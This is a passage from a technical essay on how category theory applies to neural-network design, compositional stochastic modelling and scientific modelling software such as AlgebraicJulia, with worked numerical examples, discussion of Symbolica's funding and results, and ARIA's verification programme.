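A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, whereas composing a cell with itself three times gives three separate sets of weights. A copying map ties them together by sending one set to all three places. Gavranović and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such structures, the weights always come with copying and discarding operations that obey two of the laws for copying in a Markov category. They derive the full network from its cell in several cases, but only conjecture the general link between cells and the networks that repeat them. The cell can be any function, and the theory doesn't yet help to choose the nonlinear functions in it, though they believe it should.

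### Training as composition

An older line of work applies the same approach to learning. Suppose one stage of a model predicts a delivery's delay as 2 times the wind speed, and the next predicts the cost as 3 times the delay. A wind speed of 1 gives a delay of 2 and a cost of 6, but the actual cost turns out to be 12. The second stage can learn from the pair (2, 12). The first stage has no target, because nobody recorded the delay.

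In *Backprop as Functor*, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) solve this by adding a request function, which calculates a target for the stage before. A learner has four parts: a set of possible weights, a function that makes predictions, a rule that updates the weights, and a request function. If the error is half the squared difference, the request is the stage's input minus the slope of the error with respect to that input. Here the request is 2 − (6 − 12) × 3 = 20, so the first stage trains on the pair (1, 20). With a step size of 0.01, its weight moves from 2 to 2 − 0.01 × (2 − 20) = 2.18, the same result as differentiating the whole model at once. The second weight moves to 3.12, and the predicted cost rises to 6.8.

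A delay of 20 would be a poor estimate, since a delay of 4 already explains the invoice. The value of 20 serves only to make the first stage's update correct.

By the theorem, splitting a model into parts, turning each part into a gradient-descent learner and joining the learners gives the same result as turning the whole model into a learner. This holds for any fixed step size and for error functions whose slope determines the target. Squared error qualifies, but absolute error doesn't, because its slope is always 1 or −1. The theorem doesn't show that training works, and Fong and colleagues note that an update need not improve the fit. With a step size of 1, for example, the two weights jump to 20 and 15 and the predicted cost to 300.

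*Neural Nets via Forward State Transformation and Backward Loss Transformation* (2018) followed soon after. Gavranović and colleagues credit Cruttwell and others (2022) with a full categorical account of gradient-based learning. These results explain why existing software can differentiate a network piece by piece, as engineers had been doing since the 1980s.

### Looking for a design that came from the theory

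To support the stronger claim, somebody would have to derive a new architecture from category theory, train it, and compare it with a strong baseline. Gavranović and colleagues report no trained network in their main text. Mahadevan's *Rethinking AI* proposes functors as a foundation for AI and generalises known methods such as causal inference and deep learning. The University of Cambridge has announced a grant to Jamie Vicary and Pietro Liò to explore new architectures based on category theory and sheaf theory (a way of fitting local data together), but this is still a plan.

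None of the work discussed here passes the test. It is a small sample of a scattered literature, so a less prominent paper may well contain an example.

### What Symbolica promised and what it released

Symbolica had the money to try categorical deep learning. George Morgan, a former engineer on Tesla's autopilot, founded the company to work on symbolic reasoning. According to Lessard and Gavranović, who led its research, it first tried to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs (graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes), and turned to categorical deep learning after this proved unviable.

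In April 2024 Symbolica announced $33m in funding, led by the investor Vinod Khosla. *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Morgan promised "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer", the architecture behind today's large language models. He told VentureBeat that the company was building a description of how to generate architectures that would need less data and be easier to interpret. Semafor's *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI* reported a hope more relevant to safety, that category theory would build rules and guardrails into the models from the start. Khosla admitted to Goldman that he didn't understand the paper, so his investment is weak evidence for the theory.

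The collaboration did not last, and *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) calls the company a "cautionary tale". By Baez's account, Morgan was never fully convinced by category theory and still preferred hypergraphs. Morgan fired some of the category theorists, and another resigned. Non-disclosure agreements prevent them from discussing it, and Baez is a friend of many people in the field, so the public record is probably one-sided. Baez lists Neil Ghani, one of the theorists Morgan had hired, among the people at Glaive, a Glasgow laboratory that applies category theory to AI verification with ARIA's support.

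Everything that Symbolica announced on its blog between December 2025 and March 2026 was software for AI agents. Its main product, Agentica, lets a language model work in a persistent Python session and pass subtasks to copies of itself. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples:

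| Model | Alone | With Agentica | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81, rising to $6.94 |
| GPT 5.2 | 59.81% (107 of the 120 puzzles) | 70.27% | $2.05, rising to $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37, rising to $10.40 |

The agent is 350 lines of Python. A month later, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported an unverified score of 36.08 per cent on the public games of a harder, interactive benchmark, again with Opus 4.6. When the benchmark launched, ARC Prize (2026), which runs it, reported that frontier AI scored 0.26 per cent.

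These are real gains, but neither report mentions category theory. Agentica checks types, which are closely connected to category theory, but Symbolica describes type checking as standard practice. The underlying models are transformers trained by Anthropic and OpenAI, the architecture Morgan had promised to beat. The company may have trained a categorical architecture and found that it performed poorly, or it may have dropped the idea before testing it fairly. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

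### Structure against scale

A sceptic can accept every theorem and still object that the framework redescribes designs engineers had already found. Convolutional layers and recurrent networks are decades older than the theory. The sceptic can also argue that a network learns whatever structure it needs from data. In the two-warehouse example, suppose we fit an unrestricted matrix to past records and a copy of each record with the warehouses swapped. If one matrix fits best, swapping its two rows and then its two columns gives a matrix that fits equally well. So if the best fit is unique, it has the form with a and b, even though nobody imposed that form.

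Defenders reply that the principle of symmetry has led to new designs, such as convolutional networks for data on a sphere, so a generalisation of it might do the same. They also argue that a network that starts with the right structure only has to learn the rest in training.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this second reply in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects collide, and trained standard and equivariant transformers to predict the objects' next positions from the last two. Rotating, reflecting or moving a scene changes an equivariant transformer's predictions in the same way. When data were limited, the equivariant transformer did better, but adding randomly transformed copies of the scenes to the training data largely closed the gap. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had the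 lower error at every computing budget they tried, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations.

This result counts against the view that scale makes structure irrelevant, but it comes from one simulated problem with an exact symmetry. The budgets count theoretical operations, but real training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant code ran into hardware bottlenecks. Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge that prominent models of protein folding and of molecular shapes dropped equivariance because it brought no benefit. Even the standard transformer had built-in structure, since both networks had to move each object rigidly, and this constraint improved accuracy substantially.

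The result supports equivariance, not category theory in particular. The equivariant transformer came from geometric algebra and was published in 2023, before the name "categorical deep learning" appeared in print.

Exact symmetry can also be the wrong assumption, because no two warehouses are exactly alike. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) measures how far a layer departs from it. One applies the transformation to the input before the layer, then to the output instead, and divides the size of the difference between the two results by the size of the weights times the size of the input. If the forecasting layer has 0.7 on the diagonal but 0.2 and 0.3 elsewhere, the departure is about 0.1. Doubling all the weights leaves this figure unchanged. Like the distances between kernels, this measure gives a verifier a number to use in place of a yes-or-no law, but it concerns only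 the symmetry.

### What a world model gains

An architecture can guarantee only what holds for every setting of its weights, but such guarantees can be useful. If the last operation in a valve controller caps its output at 1, no verifier has to prove that the output stays below 1.2. If a model of several warehouses only moves goods between them, its predictions can't increase the total stock, however badly training goes.

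But most safety specifications depend on the weights. Suppose a recurrent network trained on the warehouse's data learns to multiply the previous stock by 1.5 instead of 0.5. Deliveries of 20, 30 and 40 tonnes now give stocks of 20, 60 and 130, and the predictions keep growing. The networks with multipliers 0.5 and 1.5 both satisfy the homomorphism condition, but only the first resembles the warehouse. Somebody still has to check the trained weights with the methods of the last section and bound the network's error against the real system.

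The same limit applies to the most ambitious hope of Gavranović and colleagues, "verifiable AI" based on networks that can learn only well-typed functions or verifiably correct logical arguments. A network that could write only valid probabilistic models would be valuable to ARIA, but those models, like the programs that SafeStan accepts, could still describe the world incorrectly.

Weight sharing helps a verifier in one respect. If ten otherwise identical suppliers run copies of one trained controller, one proof covers all ten, much as CompMDP had to solve a repeated component only once.

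## Whether random processes in continuous time fit the framework

A recurrent network moves forward one step at a time, as the warehouse model does, but machines can break down between steps and tanks empty continuously. A kernel maps one input to one output, such as the state now to the state in ten hours, but a safety claim usually concerns the whole path in between, because a reactor can overheat at hour 6 and cool by hour 10.

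### A machine that fails and recovers

Suppose a machine fails at a rate of 0.01 an hour and engineers repair it at a rate of 0.1 an hour. Over a very short time of h hours, a working machine then fails with probability of about 0.01h. This is a continuous-time Markov process, in which the chance of the next jump depends only on the present state. Its rates form a table H, whose rows sum to 0 because whatever leaves one state arrives in the other:

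| From | To working | To down |
|---|---|---|
| Working | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Down | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The kernel for t hours is the matrix exponential exp(tH), which is the sum of the identity, tH, (tH)²/2, (tH)³/6 and so on. For ten hours it is:

| Now | Working in ten hours | Down in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.939 | 0.061 |
| Down | 0.606 | 0.394 |

Multiplying this table by itself gives the twenty-hour kernel. The probability that a working machine is down at the end of that period is 0.939 × 0.061 + 0.061 × 0.394 = 0.081, which matches exp(20H). So kernels for successive periods compose exactly as the laws require.

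The chance that the machine is down at hour 10 is 0.061, but the chance that it has failed at least once by then is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 0.095. In more than a third of the runs with a failure, the machine is working again at hour 10. If a single failure releases toxic gas, the relevant probability is 0.095, and repeatedly multiplying the ten-hour table cannot produce it.

Checking more often helps only if repairs are slow. The chance of finding the machine down at one or more of ten hourly checks is 0.091, close to the 0.095 chance of a failure. If repairs took six minutes on average, the chance of a failure would still be 0.095, but the hourly checks would catch one with probability only 0.010.

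The usual remedy is to record the relevant history in the state. If we delete the repair rate, a failed machine stays failed, and the chance that it is down at hour 10 becomes 0.095. Other kinds of claim each require their own enlarged model. To check that the machine never fails twice, we add a failure counter to the state, and to check that it is never down for three hours in a row, we add a clock that measures how long it has been down.

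One can also treat the whole path as a single random output. In Fritz's *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (2019), a process is a family of distributions, one for each time over the histories up to that time, such that forgetting the latest value turns each distribution into the one before. His theorems then apply to entire processes. He says the axioms of a Markov category cannot express time itself, and suggests adding an operation that shifts it.

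He uses whole-number times and regards the extension to continuous time as fairly obvious, but it needs some care. An alarm that sounds for a single instant at a random moment is silent with probability 1 at any time chosen in advance, and so is an alarm that never sounds. Checking them at a list of such times, even an infinite list, therefore can't distinguish the two. Probabilists avoid this problem by admitting only paths without such isolated instants, and these paths form one of the well-behaved spaces on which kernels and conditionals exist. A kernel from starting states to whole paths is then legitimate, but knowing that it exists doesn't help to calculate 0.095.

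### Two machines and one repair crew

In the long run each machine is down 1/11 of the time. Two machines with separate crews don't influence each other, so parallel composition applies, and both are down at once 1/121 (about 0.0083) of the time.

Suppose the two machines share one crew, which repairs one machine at a time. The number of broken machines rises from 0 to 1 at rate 0.02 and from 1 to 2 at rate 0.01, and it falls by one at rate 0.1. In the long run the rises and falls balance, so one broken machine is 0.2 times as likely as none, and two are 0.1 times as likely as one. Both are down with probability 0.02/1.22 = 0.0164, about twice the earlier probability.

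Putting two ten-hour kernels side by side can't give this result. The second machine's chance of repair depends on the first machine's state throughout the ten hours, and a kernel relates only the states at the start and the end. Rates are easier to combine, because at most one jump happens in a very short time. A modeller can list the joint states, let the rate of each jump depend on both machines, and then calculate the kernel. The drawback is that n machines have 2ⁿ joint states.

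### Cutting a process into open pieces

*Coarse-Graining Open Markov Processes* (Baez and Courser, 2017) points out that splitting a large Markov process into subsets of its states doesn't give smaller Markov processes, because probability flows in and out of each subset. *A Compositional Framework for Markov Processes* (Baez, Fong and Pollard, 2015) therefore defines open Markov processes, in which some states are inputs or outputs where the rest of the world can add or remove probability. Two open Markov processes compose when the outputs of the first become the inputs of the second.

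*Open Markov processes* (2016) gives the example of diffusion across two membranes in series. In a simplified version, the left compartment always holds 100 particles and the right one 20. Each particle crosses the first membrane at rate 1 an hour in either direction, and the second at rate 3. If the middle compartment holds p particles, the net flow is 100 − p through the first membrane and 3(p − 20) through the second. In a steady state these are equal, so p is 40 and the flow is 60 an hour. Electrical resistors in series behave the same way, and Baez and colleagues make this analogy exact for processes that satisfy detailed balance.

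"Black boxing" an open Markov process gives the relation between populations and flows at its inputs and outputs in any steady state. Black boxing a composite process gives the same result as black boxing the pieces and joining the results. The original theorem required detailed balance, but *A Compositional Framework for Reaction Networks* (2017) covers every open Markov process.

Baez and Courser add maps that merge states. With two identical machines, one can merge "only the first is down" and "only the second is down", because the process leaves both states at the same rates. If the second machine fails at rate 0.02 instead of 0.01, the merger is no longer exact, because the chance of a second breakdown then depends on which machine is still working. Baez and Courser prove that black boxing is compatible with exact mergers.

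These theorems don't establish a safety claim, for two reasons. First, black boxing keeps only steady states. Suppose the middle compartment also opens onto a dead-end chamber. In a steady state there is no net flow into the chamber, so the black box stays the same, but the middle compartment now takes longer to fill. A verifier therefore can't use the black box to check whether the compartment reaches 35 particles within an hour.

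The other limitation, which is more serious for ARIA, is that the theory composes systems in the easier way, as with Watanabe's robot tasks. Gluing joins regions of one state diagram, and placing two open processes side by side also adds their state counts, but the state counts of machines running at the same time multiply.

### Estimating a hidden state

The state often cannot be observed directly. A hidden Markov model consists of a process in discrete time and a noisy observation of each state. *Hidden Markov Models and the Bayes Filter in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Klingler and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the Bayes filter, the standard method for inferring the state, to any Markov category with conditionals.

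Suppose the same machine has a warning light that, each hour, is red with probability 0.9 if the machine is down and 0.05 if it is working. If the machine was working an hour ago, it is now down with probability 0.0095, which rises to 0.15 after one red light. The filter then applies the one-hour kernel to predict the machine's state at the next reading, which gives 0.14, and a second red light raises this to 0.75. Each hour the filter needs only its latest estimate and the new reading, whereas conditioning on all the readings at once would involve every possible history, and the number of histories doubles each hour.

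The same diagrams produce the Kalman filter, which engineers use for linear systems with Gaussian noise, and a filter for systems where we know which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are. Fritz and colleagues believe the second filter is new and may be useful in information security. They also prove that the sequence of estimates is a Markov chain. This could help a verifier, because a controller that acts on the estimate can then be included in an ordinary Markov model. But the estimate can be any number between 0 and 1, so this model has infinitely many states even though the machine has two. The paper uses exact conditionals in discrete time, and its theory would have to be generalised to treat some approximate filters.

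### Noise at every instant

Many physical quantities change under constant small disturbances. A stochastic differential equation describes this as

dX = f(X) dt + σ(X) dB,

where f is the average trend, σ sets the strength of the noise, and B is Brownian motion, whose change over an hour is normally distributed with variance 1 and independent of the past.

The simplest of these equations already fit the framework. Suppose a tank's pressure deviates from normal by X, drifts back at rate X an hour, and has noise with σ = 1. After 0.69 hours, half of any initial deviation remains and the noise has added a variance of 0.375. This 0.69-hour transition is one of the Gaussian kernels from the first section. Applying it twice leaves a quarter of the deviation and a variance of 0.25 × 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.469, the same as the equation gives for twice the time.

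Claims about whole paths are harder than claims about a single time. If X has noise but no trend and starts at 0, it is above 2 after an hour with probability 0.023. The probability that it goes above 2 at some point during the hour is twice that, 0.046, because a path that reaches 2 is equally likely to finish the hour above or below it. The highest value along the path isn't normally distributed, so it lies outside the Gaussian category.

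DOTS covers stochastic systems only in part. Libkind and Myers work out two examples in detail, open Petri nets and deterministic Moore machines, and neither is random. Their theory also allows random Moore machines, but these run in discrete time, and its ordinary differential equations have no noise. The 2025 paper has no section on stochastic differential equations, and a full categorical account of them still seems to be missing.

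There is a technical reason why it may not follow easily from the account of ordinary equations, which rests on first derivatives. If X is pure noise starting from 0, the ordinary chain rule implies that the average of X² never changes. In fact it rises by 1 every hour. The correct rule, due to Kiyosi Itô, adds a term with a second derivative, so any map between noisy systems has to take account of it. (A rival convention keeps the ordinary rule but makes averages harder to calculate.)

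### Petri nets with data, clocks and noise

ARIA's programme is investing in a formalism that combines all these kinds of change, called stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs). HASH, a company that leads the programme's work on how people interact with its tools, describes them in *SDCPNs: A Common Language for Complex Systems* (September 2026), a post in the notebook that Ink & Switch hosts for the programme. The post's main example is a supplier who delivers liquid nitrogen to a customer's tank and decides when to refill it.

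**Tokens and transitions.** In a plain Petri net, places hold tokens, and a transition fires by removing tokens from some places and adding them to others. The tank holds up to 54 units and starts with 42. When the level falls to 15, the supplier orders a load of 12 units, with at most two loads on order at once. The net shows what can happen and in what order. For instance, the level can never return above 15 + 24 = 39, so the tank can't overfill. In a variant, the supplier ignores evaporation and reorders after the customer has drawn 8 units. This version can deadlock, with the tank empty, fewer than 8 units drawn since the last order, and no transition able to fire.

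**Random delays.** The next version gives each transition a rate. The customer draws a unit at rate 0.80 an hour, a unit boils off at rate 0.16, and the tanker arrives at rate 1/6. The transition with the shortest random delay fires first, and this is the customer's with probability 0.80/1.127 = 0.71. The net is now a continuous-time Markov process, like the machine. A second customer shares the tanker, so the two can compete for it. If the first customer's tank reaches its reorder level, here 16 units, just after the tanker has left for the other site, the supplier needs about 9 + 4 + 6 = 19 hours to reach it, but the stock lasts only about 17. The delays are unrealistic, because a journey with a mean of six hours takes less than thirty minutes 8 per cent of the time.

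Tokens can carry data, which Petri-net theorists call colour. Each tanker token now records its gas, and a guard (a condition on the data) stops an oxygen tanker from collecting nitrogen. HASH reports that, with three tankers, using two for oxygen instead of one can completely eliminate oxygen stockouts. This can only mean that no stockouts appeared in simulation, because the journeys still have random delays with no upper limit, and a long enough delay will empty any tank.

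A token's data can also change according to a differential equation while the token sits in a place. One token now carries the tank's level and pressure as real numbers. When the pressure reaches 8, a relief valve opens and 0.4 units escape. A journey time is drawn at dispatch from a more realistic distribution, and a clock on the token counts it down. The supplier's plant also breaks down every 90 hours on average and takes 24 hours to restart. While it is down, tankers come from a more distant plant.

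The differential equation can also include a Brownian term, which adds continuous noise. HASH's gas model doesn't use one because its customers draw gas at a constant rate. HASH does use Brownian terms for road conditions in its model of eight trucks and for contamination inside the machines in its model of a semiconductor factory.

Petrinaut, HASH's open-source tool, lets users build such models, run them and ask an AI assistant for help.

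### From air traffic to ARIA

Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom of NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, developed these nets to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by observation. *Piecewise deterministic Markov processes represented by dynamically coloured Petri nets* (Everdij and Blom, 2005) introduced the version without Brownian noise. They had submitted the paper in 2001, long before the terms "open Markov process" and "Markov category" were in use. Powerful mathematics already existed for processes that mix jumps and differential equations, but writing down such a process for a complex operation was very hard. Petri nets made this easier by letting a modeller build a small net for each part and then connect them.

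In *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata, Stochastic Differential Equations and Petri Nets*, Everdij and Blom (2010) model an aircraft whose engine and navigation system fail and recover at random. They draw a Petri net each for the aircraft, the engine and the navigation system, then add transitions that switch the aircraft to a different equation of motion when either system is down. They also show how, under certain conditions, to translate a stochastically and dynamically coloured Petri net (SDCPN) into a stochastic hybrid automaton or a hybrid stochastic differential equation with the same probabilistic behaviour. A modeller can therefore specify a system in one formalism and analyse it in another.

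This is much of what ARIA hopes to get from a categorical substrate, and Everdij and Blom did it without category theory. The remaining work is to do it piece by piece. Their translation to an automaton starts from the finished net and lists every combination of discrete conditions. One aircraft has 8, because the engine and the navigation each work or don't, and the aircraft is flying or has landed. Ten aircraft need only 70 places in the net but have 8¹⁰, or about a billion, combinations. With a categorical theory, one could in principle define each aircraft's interface, translate the aircraft separately, and prove that joining the translations gives the right model of the whole. The theory could also supply maps that simplify one aircraft without invalidating proofs about the rest. No such theorem for SDCPNs seems to be public. HASH's post doesn't mention category theory and leaves formal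 reasoning about large composed models to other teams in the programme.

### What the proofs cover

HASH lists several properties that a program can prove for a plain net by exploring every state the net can reach, such as the absence of deadlocks or an upper limit on the tokens in a place. These proofs don't cover probabilities, but they still hold after some refinements. Adding rates or guards to a net can't make a new sequence of events possible, so the plain net is a sound over-approximation of the refined one. Replacing the tank's unit tokens with a continuous level and pressure is a bigger change, and a proof may no longer hold after it. Venting provably never happens in the first model but happens repeatedly in the last.

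A finite net with exponential delays also allows reliable numerical answers. The machine can be modelled with a clock that ticks at random, on average 0.1 times an hour. At each tick, a working machine fails with probability 0.1 and a broken one always recovers. This reproduces the original rates exactly and turns the process into a discrete chain with a random number of steps. In ten hours there is one tick on average, and eight or more occur with probability 0.00001, so a program that considers at most seven ticks makes an error no larger than that. PRISM uses this method and could probably handle the gas model with two customers, which has perhaps 100,000 states if both tanks are the same size, but HASH reports no such calculation.

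HASH says these proofs no longer apply directly once tokens carry real numbers, and it calls formal guarantees for models with continuous state and noise an open research problem. In practice engineers run simulations, and for very rare events they steer the simulations towards the event. Suppose a collision requires two aircraft to pass through nine stages of decreasing separation, each with probability 0.1 given the one before. One can run 1,000 simulations of the first stage, start 1,000 new ones from those that got through, and repeat for each later stage. In the ideal case, these 9,000 partial runs estimate the probability to within about 30 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about 12 billion runs for the same accuracy. Restarting is valid because the future depends only on the present state, and Everdij and Blom's translations establish that this holds even at random moments,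 such as the first time the aircraft come within five kilometres. The result is still an estimate, and it will be too low if collisions mostly happen by a route that none of the early runs took.

A certificate can bound the probability of failure over a whole path without simulation. Suppose a cooler lowers a tank's pressure by 1 unit an hour on average, noise adds a variance of 1 an hour, and the tank fails if the pressure ever rises 3 units above its present level. Let x be the rise so far and V(x) = e^(2(x−3)), which is 1 at failure. Itô's rule gives V's average rate of change as −1 × V′ + ½ × V″ = −2V + 2V = 0. V is therefore a supermartingale, and the probability of ever failing is at most V(0) = e^(−6), or about 0.0025. Without the second-derivative term, e^(10(x−3)) would also seem to qualify, and would wrongly give a bound of about 10⁻¹³.

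For an SDCPN, a certificate must satisfy a condition like this one in every discrete mode and account for every jump between modes. That is manageable for one aircraft with 8 modes, but each truck in HASH's fleet has 19 data fields, and the trucks compete for two service bays. HASH's results for the fleet come from simulation, and no published certificate seems to cover a model of that size.

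## What category-theoretic software has achieved in scientific modelling

Earlier software treats scientific models as diagrams that users can join together. Its record is probably the best evidence on how ARIA's programme might turn out, because some of the same people built it. In *AlgebraicJulia*, Patterson (2022) describes a family of open-source packages that apply category theory in the programming language Julia. He lists eight core developers, including Libkind, who now helps to lead ARIA's theory area, and Owen Lynch, whom Baez, on his blog Azimuth, expected to help build the programme's categorical core. The central package, Catlab, supplies general operations such as gluing two structures together, and other packages apply these operations to particular kinds of model.

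### Gluing disease models

One of those packages, AlgebraicPetri, builds epidemic models. Libkind, Baas and colleagues (2022), in *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling*, use it to model a disease in a partly vaccinated population. Each place in their Petri nets is a population, and each transition is an event. Infection, for example, takes in one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people. They start from three small nets:

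- Unvaccinated people are susceptible, infected or recovered.
- Vaccinated people are uninfected, infected or recovered.
- The two groups can infect each other, and susceptible people can become vaccinated.

The user then writes a wiring diagram, which lists the populations and the nets that share each of them. For instance, the first two nets share the recovered population. The software puts the nets side by side, giving ten places, and merges the places that the diagram marks as shared, leaving five. It keeps all seven transitions unchanged. It then turns the result into differential equations, in which the rate of each transition is a constant times the product of its input populations.

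Each population therefore changes at the sum of the rates from the separate nets. Suppose that in one day unvaccinated people cause 3 new infections among the unvaccinated, vaccinated people cause 0.4, and 1 unvaccinated person recovers. The number of infected unvaccinated people then rises by 2.4. A programmer who adds vaccination to a handwritten model has to find every equation that needs a new term and can easily miss one. Libkind and colleagues can also turn each net into equations before gluing, with provably the same result.

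This guarantee covers the model's structure but not its numbers. In another example, they compose a malaria model from people, mosquitoes and bites, and try three versions of the bite component without changing the other two. In the simplest version the infection dies out, and they conclude that this version doesn't fit what people observe. The conclusion is right, but their reason seems to be wrong, because the rates in their published notebook leave out the numbers of people (2,000) and mosquitoes (1,000) available to infect. This makes the rates at least a thousand times too small. With those numbers included, infections would grow without limit. The software composed the parts faithfully, and a check on units would probably have exposed the mistake.

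### Splitting a model by age

To add age groups, Libkind and colleagues first give each net a type. Their type for infectious diseases has three kinds of transition: an interaction between two people, a change in one person's disease status, and a change in a person's group. The modeller labels each transition in the disease model and in a second net for the age groups with one of these kinds. The software then pairs every population with every age group, and every disease transition with every age transition of the same kind.

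Combining three disease states with two age groups gives six populations. Recovery pairs with a change of disease status in each age group, and infection pairs with each kind of contact within or between the groups. The work of doing this by hand grows quickly with the number of age groups. With ten, the vaccination model has 50 populations and 430 transitions, of which 400 are infections, 40 within an age group and 360 between different age groups.

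The types rule out several errors:

- In the type for diseases that insects carry, no transition turns a person into a mosquito, and mosquitoes can't infect each other.
- A modeller who glues two nets together can't merge a human population with a mosquito population.
- Every transition in the type for infectious diseases returns as many people as it takes in, so no typed model can create or lose people by accident.

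A type can also exclude something real. The type for insect-borne diseases doesn't allow sexual or mother-to-child transmission, so it would be wrong for Zika. A model can also pass every check and still contain a strange assumption. In the published age example, children can infect adults but adults can't infect children, so an outbreak that starts among adults never reaches a child. Libkind and colleagues mention this choice in their notebook. Adding a fourth kind of contact would remove the assumption, but the laws of composition don't require that addition.

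They also fitted the vaccination model to five months of Covid-19 data from the US state of Georgia. The fitted starting population was wrong by a factor of about ten. They present this as a reason to revise one of the model's parts, which the software makes easy, but they don't report a revised model that fits.

### Stocks and flows

Public health officials more often see stock-and-flow diagrams, where boxes stand for quantities, such as the number of infected people, and thick arrows for the flows between them. In *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams*, Baez, Li and colleagues (2022) found that existing tools had refined interfaces but could not compose models, and interpreted diagrams only as differential equations. Their package, StockFlow, glues diagrams together along shared stocks and keeps each diagram separate from its interpretation. As an example, they rebuilt a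 simplified version of a Covid-19 model used in Canada.

Their theory also covers maps that simplify a model. If 10 infected people recover and 2 die each day, a modeller can merge "recovered" and "dead" into a single stock that 12 people enter each day. A verifier would need such maps between open diagrams to carry a proof from a simple model to a detailed one, but StockFlow didn't support them at the time.

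### Physics equations, and a slow simulator

Decapodes applies the same approach to heat, fluids and other quantities that vary in space. A user describes each physical law as a small diagram, and the software joins the diagrams at their shared variables and generates a simulator. Decapodes represents space as a mesh of triangles. In a model of heat, each corner has a temperature, and heat flows along each edge at a rate that depends on the temperature difference between its ends. The flows that meet at a corner determine how its temperature changes.

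Morris, Baas and colleagues (2024), in *Decapodes*, compared it with SU2, an established open-source simulator, on two standard problems:

| Problem | Decapodes, seconds of computing per simulated second | SU2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flowing past heated cylinders | 50,400 | 94.3 | 530 |
| Air circulating between a hot wall and a cold one | 28,600 | 9.08 | 3,150 |

Decapodes took about 70 hours to simulate five seconds of the first problem, and SU2 took about eight minutes. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the programs' time-stepping methods. Decapodes calculates the next state directly from the present one, which is stable only with tiny steps, whereas SU2 solves an equation for the next state and can take much larger steps. The published timings for the second problem support this explanation. Each step took slightly less time in Decapodes than in SU2, but Decapodes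 needed about 400,000 steps per simulated second and SU2 needed 100.

The two simulators' temperatures differed by 1.4 per cent on average in the first problem and 3.7 per cent in the second. Their velocities differed by 34 and 24 per cent. The velocity percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a small difference is a large percentage where the fluid hardly moves. In the first problem the average difference was 0.1 metres a second, compared with an inflow speed of 3.4 metres a second. Morris and colleagues suspect that different starting conditions caused much of the disagreement.

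Morris and colleagues also claim that Decapodes can formally guarantee that a simulation models the physics it describes, which is too strong. The theory handles conditions at the edges of the region elegantly, but the software overwrites the values there after each calculation, and they haven't studied how this affects the result. They note that a successfully generated simulator may be unstable. A safety proof would need a bound on the distance between the simulator's output and the true solution of the equations, and Decapodes doesn't provide one.

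*Porous Convection in the Discrete Exterior Calculus with Geometric Multigrid* (2025) compares a faster type of solver with two standard ones on a Decapodes model of heat and flow in a porous material. The talk *Building Modeling and Simulation Tools on Discrete Exterior Calculus Foundations* (2025) describes the software as working in up to three dimensions.

### CatColab and alifib

CatColab, from the Topos Institute, brings this work to the web browser. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) describes it as an app for collaborative, formal and declarative modelling, and explains how Cuffaro is integrating Decapodes into it. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) describes an earlier browser tool, ModelCollab, that let groups build stock-and-flow models. The paper also explains how CatColab is based on double categories, the kind of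 structure that DOTS uses.

CatColab can analyse some kinds of model without any numbers, including causal loop diagrams. Suppose a warehouse's stock rises when its supplier sends more, and the supplier sends less when the stock rises. The diagram shows the first effect as an arrow with a plus sign and the second as an arrow with a minus sign. Signs multiply along a path, so the loop is negative, and a disturbance tends to correct itself. CatColab can search a large diagram for such loops. This is useful for people discussing a policy, but it can't establish that the stock stays above 40 tonnes.

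The newest tool, alifib, is further from applications, and no model of a physical system written in it seems to be public as of October 2026. Ink & Switch introduces it as an experimental programming language and interactive proof assistant in which diagrams are the programs that the computer checks and runs. In most proof assistants, a diagram is only a picture of a formula. Working with diagrams directly should remove much of the bookkeeping, because two formulas that differ only in how the boxes are grouped are the same diagram. A series of redrawings that proves an equation is also a diagram, with one more dimension, so alifib can check it too. In ARIA's programme, alifib is probably part of the categorical core.

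### Little of it handles probability

ARIA needs world models that represent uncertainty, but most of these tools produce differential equations with a single solution. Libkind and colleagues mention that one can simulate a Petri net with random events, but they work with deterministic differential equations and leave stochastic ones to future work. Decapodes is also deterministic, and StockFlow's published semantics covers only ordinary differential equations, although Baez and colleagues note that some older stock-and-flow packages already offered Markov chain Monte Carlo and Kalman filtering.

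The difference matters most when numbers are small. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average, and infection and recovery happen at constant rates. The differential equations predict that a single case always starts an outbreak. If events are random, the same Petri net gives a 50 per cent chance that the infection dies out. A specification that limits the probability of an outbreak has no useful meaning under the differential equations.

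Some work deals with probability. HASH's Petrinaut simulates random delays and noise, as the last section described. Topos Institute's *Collaborative Modelling* lists a project on the algebra of statistical models and another, with VERSES Research, on a theory of perception and action that uses Bayesian inference. But none of the main AlgebraicJulia tools described here computes a posterior or a certified bound on a probability. Users can estimate a model's rates by passing it to other Julia packages, as the Georgia study did.

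### Who uses it

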